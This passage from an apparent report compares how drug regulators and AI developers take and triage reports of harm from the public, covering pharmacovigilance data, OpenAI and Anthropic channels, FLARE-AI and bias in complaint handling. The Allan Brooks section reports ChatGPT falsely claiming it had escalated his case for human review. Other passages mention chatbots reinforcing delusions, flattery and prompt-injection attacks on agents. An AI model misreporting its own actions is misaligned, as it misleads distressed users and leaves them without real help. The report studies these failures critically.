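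In 2003, about twelve years after paroxetine's launch, the manufacturer dropped the assurance about addiction, and the regulator advised doctors not to prescribe the drug to people under 18 for depression. The evidence for the regulator's advice came from the manufacturer's own trials, in which young people given paroxetine showed more suicidal behaviour than those given a placebo. Patients' emails could not have shown that the drug was responsible, since depression itself can cause suicidal thoughts, but they could have prompted someone to examine the trial data sooner.

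A small Dutch study suggests that patients' accounts can arrive months before professionals' reports. It compared professionals' reports to Lareb with calls to a free telephone line on which patients could ask a pharmacist about their medicines. Nine previously unlisted reactions to paroxetine appeared in both, and all nine reached the telephone line first, on average 273 days earlier (95% confidence interval 89 to 458 days). This is consistent with the long delays in the Yellow Card data, because one patient may still be the first to mention a particular reaction even if most patients report late.

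Doctors' disbelief can also harm patients. In a Swedish analysis of 181 online reports about antidepressants, some patients said they had lost confidence in doctors who did not believe them, and had tried to come off the drug as a result.

### The Cumberlege review

The British government asked Julia Cumberlege, a former health minister, to review how the health system had responded to patients' concerns about pelvic mesh, the hormone pregnancy test Primodos and the epilepsy drug valproate. For her report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), her team heard from hundreds of patients and relatives, many of whom said that clinicians had dismissed them.

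Surgeons used pelvic mesh widely from the late 1990s to treat incontinence and prolapse. Women described severe lasting pain and difficulty walking, and some said doctors had told them the pain was normal or imaginary. The National Health Service suspended most use of mesh for stress incontinence in July 2018 on Cumberlege's recommendation. No single study had settled the matter, and nobody knew how many women the mesh had harmed because there was no full record of the operations. The women's combined testimony therefore carried unusual weight.

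The dispute over valproate was different because researchers had recognised a risk to unborn children decades earlier, but women said nobody had warned them. Studies eventually put the risk at about one in ten for birth defects and three to four in ten for developmental problems. In 2018 the regulator barred the drug for women and girls able to have children unless they followed a pregnancy prevention programme. The main failure was in telling patients about a known risk, and women's accounts were evidence that the warnings were not reaching them.

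Mothers who had taken Primodos believed it had caused malformations in their babies. A doctor, Isabel Gal, published evidence of a possible link in 1967, but the product stayed on sale in Britain until 1978. In 2017 an expert group convened by the regulator concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link. Cumberlege did not try to settle whether Primodos had caused the malformations, but concluded that the regulator should have acted in 1967. The mothers' belief remains in dispute, but it clearly deserved an earlier investigation.

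These cases show that doctors, companies and regulators can discount accurate accounts for years, but not how often this happens. Patients' complaints that doctors doubted and investigators later disproved rarely lead to a national inquiry, so famous cases overstate how often doubted patients turn out to be right.

### What happens when analysts leave patients out

The best recent evidence for excluding patients' reports comes from You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions Associated With Newer‐Generation Antiseizure Medications*. They searched FAERS, the American database, for severe skin reactions to newer epilepsy drugs, then repeated the analysis using only professionals' reports. Most signals became stronger. The clearest example was eslicarbazepine and DRESS, a dangerous reaction that combines a rash with abnormal blood counts and organ damage. The reporting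 odds ratio for this pair, which measures how much more often people report the reaction with this drug than with others, rose from 10.41 to 17.47. For DRESS with lamotrigine it rose from 27.30 to 43.07, and with zonisamide from 40.78 to 54.92.

Some of the rise for eslicarbazepine may be due to chance. It is based on only 33 reports, and the 95% confidence intervals (7.39 to 14.65 for all reporters, 9.90 to 30.83 for professionals) overlap. Even a real rise would not show that patients had reported DRESS wrongly.

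Accurate reports from patients can weaken a signal in professionals' reports, as an invented example shows. Suppose professionals send 300 reports on a drug, and 12 of them (4%) concern DRESS, a severe drug reaction. DRESS accounts for 0.2% of their reports on other drugs, so its share is 20 times as high for this drug. Patients then send 700 accurate reports on the same drug, all about dizziness or nausea. They also send half of all reports on other drugs, none of them about DRESS. In the combined reports, DRESS accounts for 1.2% of those on this drug and 0.1% of those on others, so the ratio falls from 20 to 12.

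Consumers send about half of all FAERS reports, but they sent only 11.2% of the study's DRESS reports for which the type of reporter was known. This is probably because diagnosing DRESS takes blood tests, so professionals are better placed to report it. Finding out whether patients also misreport DRESS would require checking their reports against medical records.

The signals were already clear with patients' reports included, and You and colleagues found no apparent false signals from non-professional reports. But they found four signals that other medicines could explain. When they excluded reports that also listed drugs known to cause severe skin reactions, these four were no longer statistically significant. Two of the four came from Japan's database, where professionals send most of the reports. The ROR for one of them, which linked gabapentin to toxic epidermal necrolysis, fell from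 4.28 to 0.78. Filtering reports by the reporter's profession would have done little about that error, which the researchers found by checking the reports' content.

How much information is lost by excluding patients also depends on the harm. Consumers sent a third of the reports of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, another severe skin reaction. For rare combinations of drug and reaction, a single report can matter. The signal for rufinamide and toxic epidermal necrolysis was based on three reports, the minimum that You and colleagues accepted.

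Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Drug-induced male infertility*, analysed consumers' and professionals' reports separately, using both FAERS and the European database. Each group's reports pointed to 13 drugs, but Gong and colleagues name only two as common to both: finasteride, which treats hair loss and an enlarged prostate, and testosterone. Beyond these, consumers' reports concentrated on hair-loss drugs and antidepressants, and professionals' reports on chemotherapy and drugs that suppress the immune system.

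The true overlap is probably larger than two. The main analysis confirmed 19 drugs in both databases, and if both lists of 13 came entirely from those 19, they would share at least seven. They may share fewer, because a drug can produce a signal in one group but not in the groups combined. Agreement between the groups is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because publicity about finasteride could have prompted reports from both patients and doctors. The consumer group in FAERS also included reports from lawyers, so its results don't reflect patients' reports alone.

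Agreement with doctors' reports is the wrong standard for judging patients' reports, because patients who only repeated what doctors had said would add numbers but little information. When a drug appears only on the patients' list, it may be a false alarm or a sign of a harm that doctors rarely see. Counting each patient's report as half a report would not distinguish between the two, and would only raise the minimum from three reports to six for harms that only patients notice.

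Requiring a doctor's confirmation is stricter still, and the result depends partly on whether the doctor answers. When French researchers asked doctors to confirm 130 reports sent through patient associations, only 40% of the doctors replied. They confirmed 34.6% of the 130 reports, so doctors who replied usually agreed with the patient. Requiring confirmation would have discarded about two-thirds of the reports, mostly because doctors did not reply.

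A better approach is to analyse each group's reports separately as well as together, and investigate a strong signal from any of the three analyses. This creates more false alarms, which someone must have time to check, and requires a record of who sent each report. Outside researchers can't always get that record. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety*, a comparison of American and British data on the skin drug dapsone, could separate consumers from professionals only in the American data, because the British regulator did not disclose the split.

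The same approach would suit an AI developer that receives reports from both software engineers and the general public. Engineers may be the first to notice that a coding agent has deleted a folder, and relatives the first to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing someone's delusions. If the developer only pools the reports, a large number of complaints from one group can hide a pattern in the other. If it excludes the public's reports, it may never learn about the second kind of harm.

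The drug studies only partly show what people with the lowest status would add, because the patients who report are not representative of the public. Only 8.5% of British adults had heard of the Yellow Card scheme in 2009. Among patients who answered Avery and colleagues' survey, 48% of those who had reported online had a degree, compared with 28% of those who had reported by post. A developer that accepts reports only through an online form could therefore let ordinary users report and still hear mainly from the better educated.

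## How AI developers receive reports from users

Large AI developers take reports from users online, through feedback buttons, web forms, email and support desks. They run separate schemes for security researchers and for their own staff, which promise reporters much more in return.

### Buttons and forms

The quickest way to report a bad reply is usually the thumbs-down button beneath it. In ChatGPT, the user presses the button, opens a list of issues, chooses "Safety or Legal concern" and follows the prompts. OpenAI does not promise a response in its instructions. Anyone using the chat can do this, but people who see the button as a way to rate answers may never find the safety option. Shared conversations, adverts and customised chatbots each have their own report option. People don't need to sign in to report a shared conversation, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal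 content in a shared link?* However, OpenAI has shown those instructions in English to readers who chose Malay.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has a thumbs-down button for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful replies, according to the usage policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Pressing it reduces the user's privacy because Anthropic then stores the whole conversation, as ConductAtlas' *Feedback Triggers Full Conversation Storage* points out. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, which protects the reporter but presumably also prevents staff from asking a follow-up question or telling the reporter what they did. A company that buys Claude for its employees can turn off the feedback buttons for all of them, as Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains.

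Anthropic also monitors an email address for complaints about Claude's replies. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* asks people who email about safety to include enough detail for staff to replicate the problem, but doesn't promise a reply. After a warning, the company may stop processing notices from people who often send "manifestly unfounded" ones. This keeps out spam, but a poorly worded report of a real fault can also look unfounded.

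Anyone can fill in OpenAI's *Report Content* form on the web. OpenAI asks for links to the content and an explanation. If the reporter thinks the content is illegal, OpenAI also asks for detailed reasons and, where possible, the specific law. The reporter must attest that the information is "truthful, accurate, and complete". OpenAI says the reporter should receive an acknowledgement. It promises to notify the owner of the content if it takes action, but doesn't promise to notify the reporter.

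This form is much better suited to reporting illegal material that another person made or shared than to reporting the chatbot that falsely told the student it had checked references. In the student's case, the fault is in the model and there is no obvious law to cite. The attestation may also discourage people who only suspect a fault, whereas people can report to the Yellow Card scheme without being certain.

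The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form in September 2025. Its researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and reported harmful replies. CCDH published the result under the title *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one account are too few to estimate a general response rate, but OpenAI apparently did not even send the acknowledgement that the form now leads people to expect.

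The French developer Mistral has a similar form. Under its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, anyone who reports a conversation gives the company a worldwide right to access both sides of it to improve its services.

### Channels for researchers and staff

People who report security holes are told more clearly what to expect. OpenAI aims to acknowledge their reports within three business days and then investigates how serious the problem is. It doesn't treat problems with what a model says or does, such as hallucinations, as security reports, and sends those to other channels.

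In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays researchers for some of the problems that the security scheme leaves out. It covers, for example, hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI will consider rewards for unlisted flaws case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions over several weeks can cause grave harm, but there may be no discrete fix to propose.

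Google's scheme for reporting AI vulnerabilities also has a narrow scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts reports of three, and directs complaints about content to separate channels.

OpenAI's employees have the best access to its reporting channels. In September 2026 the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where its models behave in unintended ways. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.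 Since April 2024, OpenAI has also run an anonymous line for employees to report suspected breaches of law or company policy.

Employees therefore have a named set of reviewers, a timetable and an appeal, while OpenAI's instructions for users offer none of these. The difference is partly reasonable, because employees send far fewer reports and can often see the logs. But the framework also favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, and the significance of users' reports usually is.

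Users can also complain on social media, where staff may notice. This worked for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but Dai and colleagues argue that it works only for problems that spread easily. The flattery affected almost everyone, and screenshots of it were often funny. A fault that affects a small group, or that takes 300 pages of conversation to show, is unlikely to go viral. Posting in public also favours people who already have a following.

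### The case of Allan Brooks

In 2025 Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations with ChatGPT that left him believing the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). They ran to more than a million words.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote in the chat that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of his report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

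None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or detect whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support desk. He described severe psychological harm, said that ChatGPT had urged him to contact government agencies about security holes it had supposedly helped him find, and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, the desk explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. He asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes, with advice to press thumbs-down on bad answers. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but the replies still did not address what he had described.

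Brooks wrote clear English, had kept the evidence and persisted through several emails. His report still failed, so a shorter one in hesitant English would probably have done no better. He contacted support only because he doubted ChatGPT's assurances. Users who believed them would not have sent OpenAI a report. Adler describes another man in distress who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. That man died in April 2025 in a confrontation with police that he had provoked.

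How often this happens is unknown. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of what the product can do and regularly testing whether it describes its abilities honestly. A developer could also have the model open a real report form whenever a user asks to report something.

### The FLARE-AI survey

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI, belonging to developers, security organisations and public incident databases. Most of the developers' forms were for security researchers; only OpenAI's content form was for general users. The table shows six of the 12 systems and FLARE-AI, a reporting system the team built afterwards.

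| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI, content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Google, AI vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

OpenAI required more from the general public than from security researchers, who have more practice at describing faults. Of the 12 reporting systems, three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only OpenAI's content form did none of these.

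Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know these channels existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or couldn't tell which one applied to a given flaw. Ordinary users are unlikely to know more. Researchers who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company, because developers rarely pass reports to competitors.

FLARE-AI first asks three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, since even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so that someone describing an accident is not asked about attackers. Only six fields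 are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30.

The reporter then gets a standard, machine-readable file and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases suited to the flaw. It doesn't store the report or ask who the reporter is, and reporters can download the file and send it themselves. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations.

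The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest group was 14 academic researchers, followed by nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team added "unknown" as an answer where the researchers had got stuck. Ordinary users were not one of the groups consulted, and the team acknowledges that the organisations were mainly North American and European. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, either overall or among people who rarely report.

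### From complaints to patterns

A developer can answer every complaint and still miss what the complaints have in common. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes complaints to banks, which must respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in its database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from those findings.

Aggregated individual reporting, a proposed alternative, has three parts. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves. Some of the resulting patterns could then lead to action, such as withdrawing an update. Bug bounties and most incident databases do only the first part at best, because they handle reports one at a time or collect news about many different systems.

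In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla gathered reports from YouTube users through a browser extension. The combined data showed patterns that no single complaint could have shown. YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos that people regretted watching, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English.

What happens to reports also depends on who runs the reporting system. A developer knows when it changed its model and can repair the fault, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can put pressure on the developer but usually has only the reports as evidence. A customer such as a hospital can't repair the AI tool it bought, but it can change how staff use the tool and press the supplier for a fix.

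In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that any such system involves. In the last column, this report extends their work by applying those choices to a developer's channel for reports from the public.

| Choice | Options | For a developer's public channel |
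|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Users and people close to them, to the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights, with security sent to specialists |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | All, but mostly near misses and harms |
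| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | The reporter chooses |
| What happens next | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Investigation, a reply, and sharing of faults that affect other developers |

Learning and accountability often conflict, because people are less willing to report problems if they might be punished. American aviation addresses this by having NASA collect reports from pilots and other workers and remove their names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use those reports to impose penalties. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme on the same model attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so the design doesn't guarantee that an industry will take part. An AI developer could similarly promise that a good-faith report won't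 lead to action against the reporter's account, even if the attached conversation breaks a usage rule.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A programmer who stops a coding agent just before it deletes a folder learns as much about the fault as one who loses the folder. But a form for reporting illegal content or policy violations does not prompt users to report near misses like this.

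### What the law requires

Most of the law on AI incidents requires companies to report to governments, and little of it covers how they should treat users. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The law has a reporting route for the public, but that route doesn't cover ordinary misbehaviour. SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on what the company has done about them, but users have no equivalent right.

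In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 85 lets any person or organisation, including users, submit a complaint to those authorities. The complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and a chatbot can give someone terrible advice without its developer breaching the Act. The EU's AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool, but only people with a professional connection to an AI provider, such as employees, can use it.

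OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. In 2026 the company's agents filled a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that this incident fits neither category cleanly.

Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to give users a channel for reporting problems. The rules also require companies to report illegal content to the government, which could discourage some users from sending in a conversation.

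### A better way to take reports

The evidence supports putting a clearly labelled "report a problem" button inside the conversation, separate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so that users don't have to search for a form. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it and where the person was, but most forms ask only for the model's name. A report sent from within the conversation can include most of this information automatically. The developer would still need a web form for people who don't use the model, or who use it through another company's product.

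Making the report button easier to use brings in more reports, including spam and complaints about answers that were merely dull. Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and one in 10,000 sends a report each week. Reading those 50,000 reports at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, a full week's work for 42 people. Software can remove duplicates and obvious spam, but doing so also affects whose reports people read.

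The form could require reporters only to say what went wrong. Everything else can be optional or appear only when relevant, as in FLARE-AI. Reporters shouldn't have to name a law, reproduce the fault or be certain that the model caused it. As a result, some reports will be too vague to investigate on their own, and staff will spend time asking for details that a longer form would have collected.

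The transcript is often the best evidence, so the form should offer to attach it and let the reporter see and trim what will be sent. The form should also state who will read the conversation, how long the company will keep it, and whether it may be used for training. A separate choice about training would let people report a harm without allowing their conversation to be used that way. Some reporters will still decline to attach anything, and others will leave out the earlier messages that led to the fault. Even a trimmed transcript may reveal private facts about someone who never agreed to share them.

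Friends and relatives also need a way to report harm, since the person affected may not recognise it. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone whose partner has heard from a model for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". These reporters may have no transcript and no right to share one. A few will exaggerate, or report a former partner out of spite. The developer can count these reports and look for a pattern, but shouldn't open a named person's conversations or restrict their account based only on such a report, except perhaps when a life is in danger. It also can't tell the reporter much about the outcome without revealing whether the other person has an account.

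Anonymous reporting would help people who fear exposing an illness or angering an employer, but it makes it harder for developers to ask follow-up questions and to notice when one person has sent a hundred reports. A random case number lets reporters answer questions and check progress without giving a name. Limiting the number of reports from each device helps with repeat reports, but the developer then has to recognise the device, which weakens the anonymity.

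Every reporter should get a receipt at once and an outcome later, even if the outcome is that staff found no fault or haven't been able to investigate. Health professionals and patients gave lack of feedback as one reason for not reporting drug reactions. That doesn't prove that replies would increase reporting, but Brooks would at least have learned from a reply whether anyone had read his account. Writing 50,000 individual replies a week would be very expensive, but staff can group reports of the same fault and send one update to each group. They would have to leave out details that could help an attacker until the fault is fixed, and a reporter whose complaint was put in the wrong group would get an answer about a different fault.

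## How triage decides which reports are believed and read

Reading 50,000 reports a week would take 42 full-time readers. A developer with only ten could read about 12,000 a week, or 1,200 if the readers spent 20 minutes on each, enough to check the conversation and write back. Someone has to choose which 1,200 reports get this closer look.

The teams that look for harm at OpenAI seem small for the number of conversations they cover. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, "a small team" reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of ChatGPT messages to review and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Many more people seem to read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project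 Lily’*, reported on this work from leaked documents, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put the number of readers in the hundreds. Since OpenAI can evidently pay people to read conversations, it partly chooses how many of them look for harm.

Reviewers also miss harms that nobody has asked them to look for. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT (MIT Media Lab copy). The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress (Khaleej Times copy). Even with the emails, OpenAI didn't see how common such conversations were.

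### Credibility and prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" to mean that a hearer believes a speaker less because of prejudice. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury won't believe a Black defendant over a white accuser. Some of the women whose doctors called their pelvic mesh pain imaginary probably suffered the same injustice.

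It can be fair to believe one person's reports less than another's. If staff could reproduce the faults in all of one person's last twenty reports, while another person's last twenty were advertisements, it is reasonable to read the first person's next report sooner. That judgement depends on what the two people did, and either could change it by sending better or worse reports. But it would be prejudice to assume that a report in broken English is probably confused, and to keep assuming so after several such reports had turned out to be right.

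Fricker says testimonial injustice can also occur before anyone speaks, when others trust a group so little that they never ask its members anything. A rule that puts every report from a free account at the bottom of the queue can have the same effect, even if no reader consciously disbelieves anyone. But reports in Hausa may go unread only because the company employs nobody who reads the language. The reporters are no better off, but the remedy is translation or hiring rather than a change of attitude.

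Even an accurate estimate of credibility is a poor guide to what to read first, because a report is most useful when it describes something staff don't already know. Suppose 60% of engineers' reports describe real faults, but staff already know about 95% of those faults. Suppose also that 20% of the public's reports describe real faults, and staff already know about half of those. Then 3% of the engineers' reports and 10% of the public's would describe a new fault. These numbers are invented, but staff are likely to know already about most of the faults reported by people who resemble the developer's own testers.

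### Reputation in bug reports

Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (2010) that Microsoft was more likely to fix a bug in Windows Vista or Windows 7 if the person who reported it had a better reputation, meaning a record of successful past reports. A fix was also more likely when the people handling the bug were on the same team or worked near each other.

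The first result may be due to the reports rather than the reporters' reputations, because people with good records may find more important bugs and describe them better. The study was observational, so it can't rule this out. The effect of working nearby is harder to explain by the quality of the bug, although people in the same building can clear up a vague report in a short conversation.

Open-source projects seem to work differently. Bhattacharya and Neamtiu, in *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models* (2011), looked for the same pattern in 512,474 bug reports from Chrome, Eclipse and three Mozilla programs. A reporter's reputation was barely correlated with the share of their bugs that eventually got fixed (0.02 to 0.15). In two of the five projects, bugs from reporters with better reputations tended to take longer to fix, the opposite of favouritism, though the correlations were moderate (0.33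 in Thunderbird and 0.48 in Eclipse). Status effects therefore depend on how an organisation handles reports.

The formula that Bhattacharya and Neamtiu used for reputation shows a problem with track records:

reputation = bugs the person opened and fixed / (bugs the person opened + 1)

Someone with 19 successes in 20 reports scores 19/21, or 0.90. Someone who has never reported anything scores 0, and so does someone who has sent 50 worthless reports. Most chatbot users who report a harm will be reporting for the first time, so a queue sorted by this formula would rank them level with people who send only worthless reports.

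A fairer formula would start everyone at the average. If 30% of all reports prove valid, staff can credit each reporter with ten imaginary past reports, three of them valid. A newcomer then scores 3/10, or 30%. The person with 19 valid reports out of 20 scores 22/30, or 73%, and the person with none valid out of 50 scores 3/60, or 5%. The starting point should be the average for all reporters, because using the average for a reporter's country or language would again judge newcomers by their group. Even then, a low score is not evidence that a reporter is unreliable if staff closed the person's first five reports without reading them.

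### Income, race and writing in consumer complaints

In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer (2021) examined how banks and lenders resolved the complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passed to them from January 2014 to March 2020. The public database doesn't show a complainant's income or race, so Haendler and Heimer used census figures for the surrounding area.

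About 5% of complaints ended in a payment. The rate was 4.21% in the fifth of areas with the lowest incomes and 6.26% in the fifth with the highest. It was 3.95% in the areas with the largest share of Black residents and 5.92% in those with the smallest. In both cases, complaints from the disadvantaged areas were about a third less likely to end in a payment, although those areas filed just as many.

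Much of this gap comes from differences in what people complained about. Poorer areas sent more complaints about debt collection and credit reports, while richer areas sent more about mortgages and credit cards. When Haendler and Heimer compared complaints about the same type of product or the same company, the link with income and race shrank by at least two-thirds but remained statistically significant.

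They also checked whether complaints from poorer areas were more poorly written, and found little difference in length or in scores on two readability formulas. However, only 39% of the complaints had a published text, and a readability score can't show whether a complaint deserved a payment. The area figures are also an imperfect guide to individuals, since a complainant in a mostly Black county may be white.

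The gap by race also changed with the administration, from 0.6 percentage points under President Obama to 2.5 under President Trump. Haendler and Heimer suggest that companies expected weaker enforcement and became less generous, especially to customers who brought them little revenue. The complaints hardly changed between the two administrations, so a difference in their quality is unlikely to explain the increase.

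The same two economists, Haendler and Heimer (2025), later gave a different account in *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, using confidential data on nearly two million complaints. They found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and that companies responded to these features of a complaint. Scrutiny by the bureau increased payments, but most of all for the same well-off people. So part of the gap probably arose because some people knew how to complain. A company could produce that part while treating every document alike, so it isn't testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. A developer that rewards explicit requests and attachments would favour the same people, even if its staff never saw a name.

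Writing style can matter even when the facts are the same. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.13 million complaints to the same bureau. After the release of ChatGPT, companies gave relief, in money or otherwise, in response to 49.3% of the complaints that a detection program classified as almost certainly AI-written, compared with 39.9% of those it classified as human-written.

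People who use ChatGPT to write a complaint may differ from other complainants in many ways. To isolate the effect of the writing, Shin and colleagues used two features of the complainant's area that made language model use more likely: better internet access and a larger share of residents who speak another language at home. They estimated that AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The method assumes that these features affect relief only through language model use. Neither feature was significantly linked to relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

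Three experiments with 1,010 Americans tested the effect more directly. Playing complaint handlers, participants read complaints that gave the same facts with varying clarity, coherence and professionalism. They were more likely to grant relief when the complaint was better presented. In the real complaints, AI writing spread first in areas where more people speak another language at home, so it may help some people whom readers would otherwise take less seriously.

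These gaps are all smaller than the one in the worked example, where triage kept group A's reports 2.7 times as often as group B's. Complainants from the richest areas got money 1.5 times as often as those from the poorest, before any adjustment, and AI-written complaints got relief 1.2 times as often as the others. But companies were expected to respond to these complaints, while an AI developer can leave a report unread.

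### Language models as sorters

A language model can read every report, so none would go unread for lack of time. OpenAI already uses models to look for misbehaviour in millions of conversations in multiple languages. But if one model sorts the whole queue, any bias it has affects every report, whereas ten human readers would each have different biases.

In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues showed that the language models of the time judged speakers of African American English more harshly, even though they showed no such bias when a prompt mentioned race openly. Those models are now obsolete, but the result explains why later researchers tested writing style as well as explicit labels.

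The next tests used medical cases. In 2025 Gourabathina and colleagues added typos, extra spaces, and hesitant or dramatic wording to patients' messages, and found that models more often advised these patients to manage the problem at home. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians, who changed their treatment decisions less when only the patient's gender or the style of the text changed. On that evidence, replacing human sorters with the models of 2025 could have made triage less fair.

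A newer study, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), is closer to the sorting of complaints. Priest took 1,000 complaints to the US consumer bureau and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, representing people of different ages, education, social class and location. The models were told to keep every fact. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a third system, Jev, which gives a probability for each outcome, then judged whether each version deserved no action, action other than payment, or money.

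Complaints written in the styles of older, better-educated and higher-status people did slightly better. The share of complaints that received money differed by less than 0.5 percentage points between any two groups of styles. The largest gap was between college and high-school styles in GPT-4o-mini. Because that model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, complaints in the high-school style were about 5% less likely to receive it. The facts of the complaint mattered far more than the style. For every system, the difference in decisions between a documented bank error and a customer's own mistake was at least 49 times as large as the difference between any two groups of styles.

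Individual decisions were less stable than these averages suggest. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, one received money and the other didn't in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact. Two other models checked the rewrites, and one flagged a material change in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. But the decisions were almost as unstable when he left out the flagged versions.

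An arbitrary refusal hurts someone seeking a refund as much as a biased one does. Arbitrary errors matter less to a developer looking for faults, because several people may report the same fault. If ten people report it and the sorter has an independent 30% chance of keeping each report, at least one gets through 97% of the time. If all ten write in a dialect that the sorter always rejects, none gets through. A 5% gap like GPT-4o-mini's would barely change the result for ten reports. But when only one person reports a fault, the sorter can discard the report because of an unlucky choice of words.

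These results can't show that a developer's own sorter is fair. Priest used only English complaints, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Judging the report instead of the reporter

Drug-safety assessors have several ways to judge a report without judging the person who sent it. The Naranjo scale asks ten questions about whether a drug caused a reaction, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and whether something else could have caused it. Answers add or subtract up to two points, and an unknown answer scores zero. A total of 0 or less makes the drug's role doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite.

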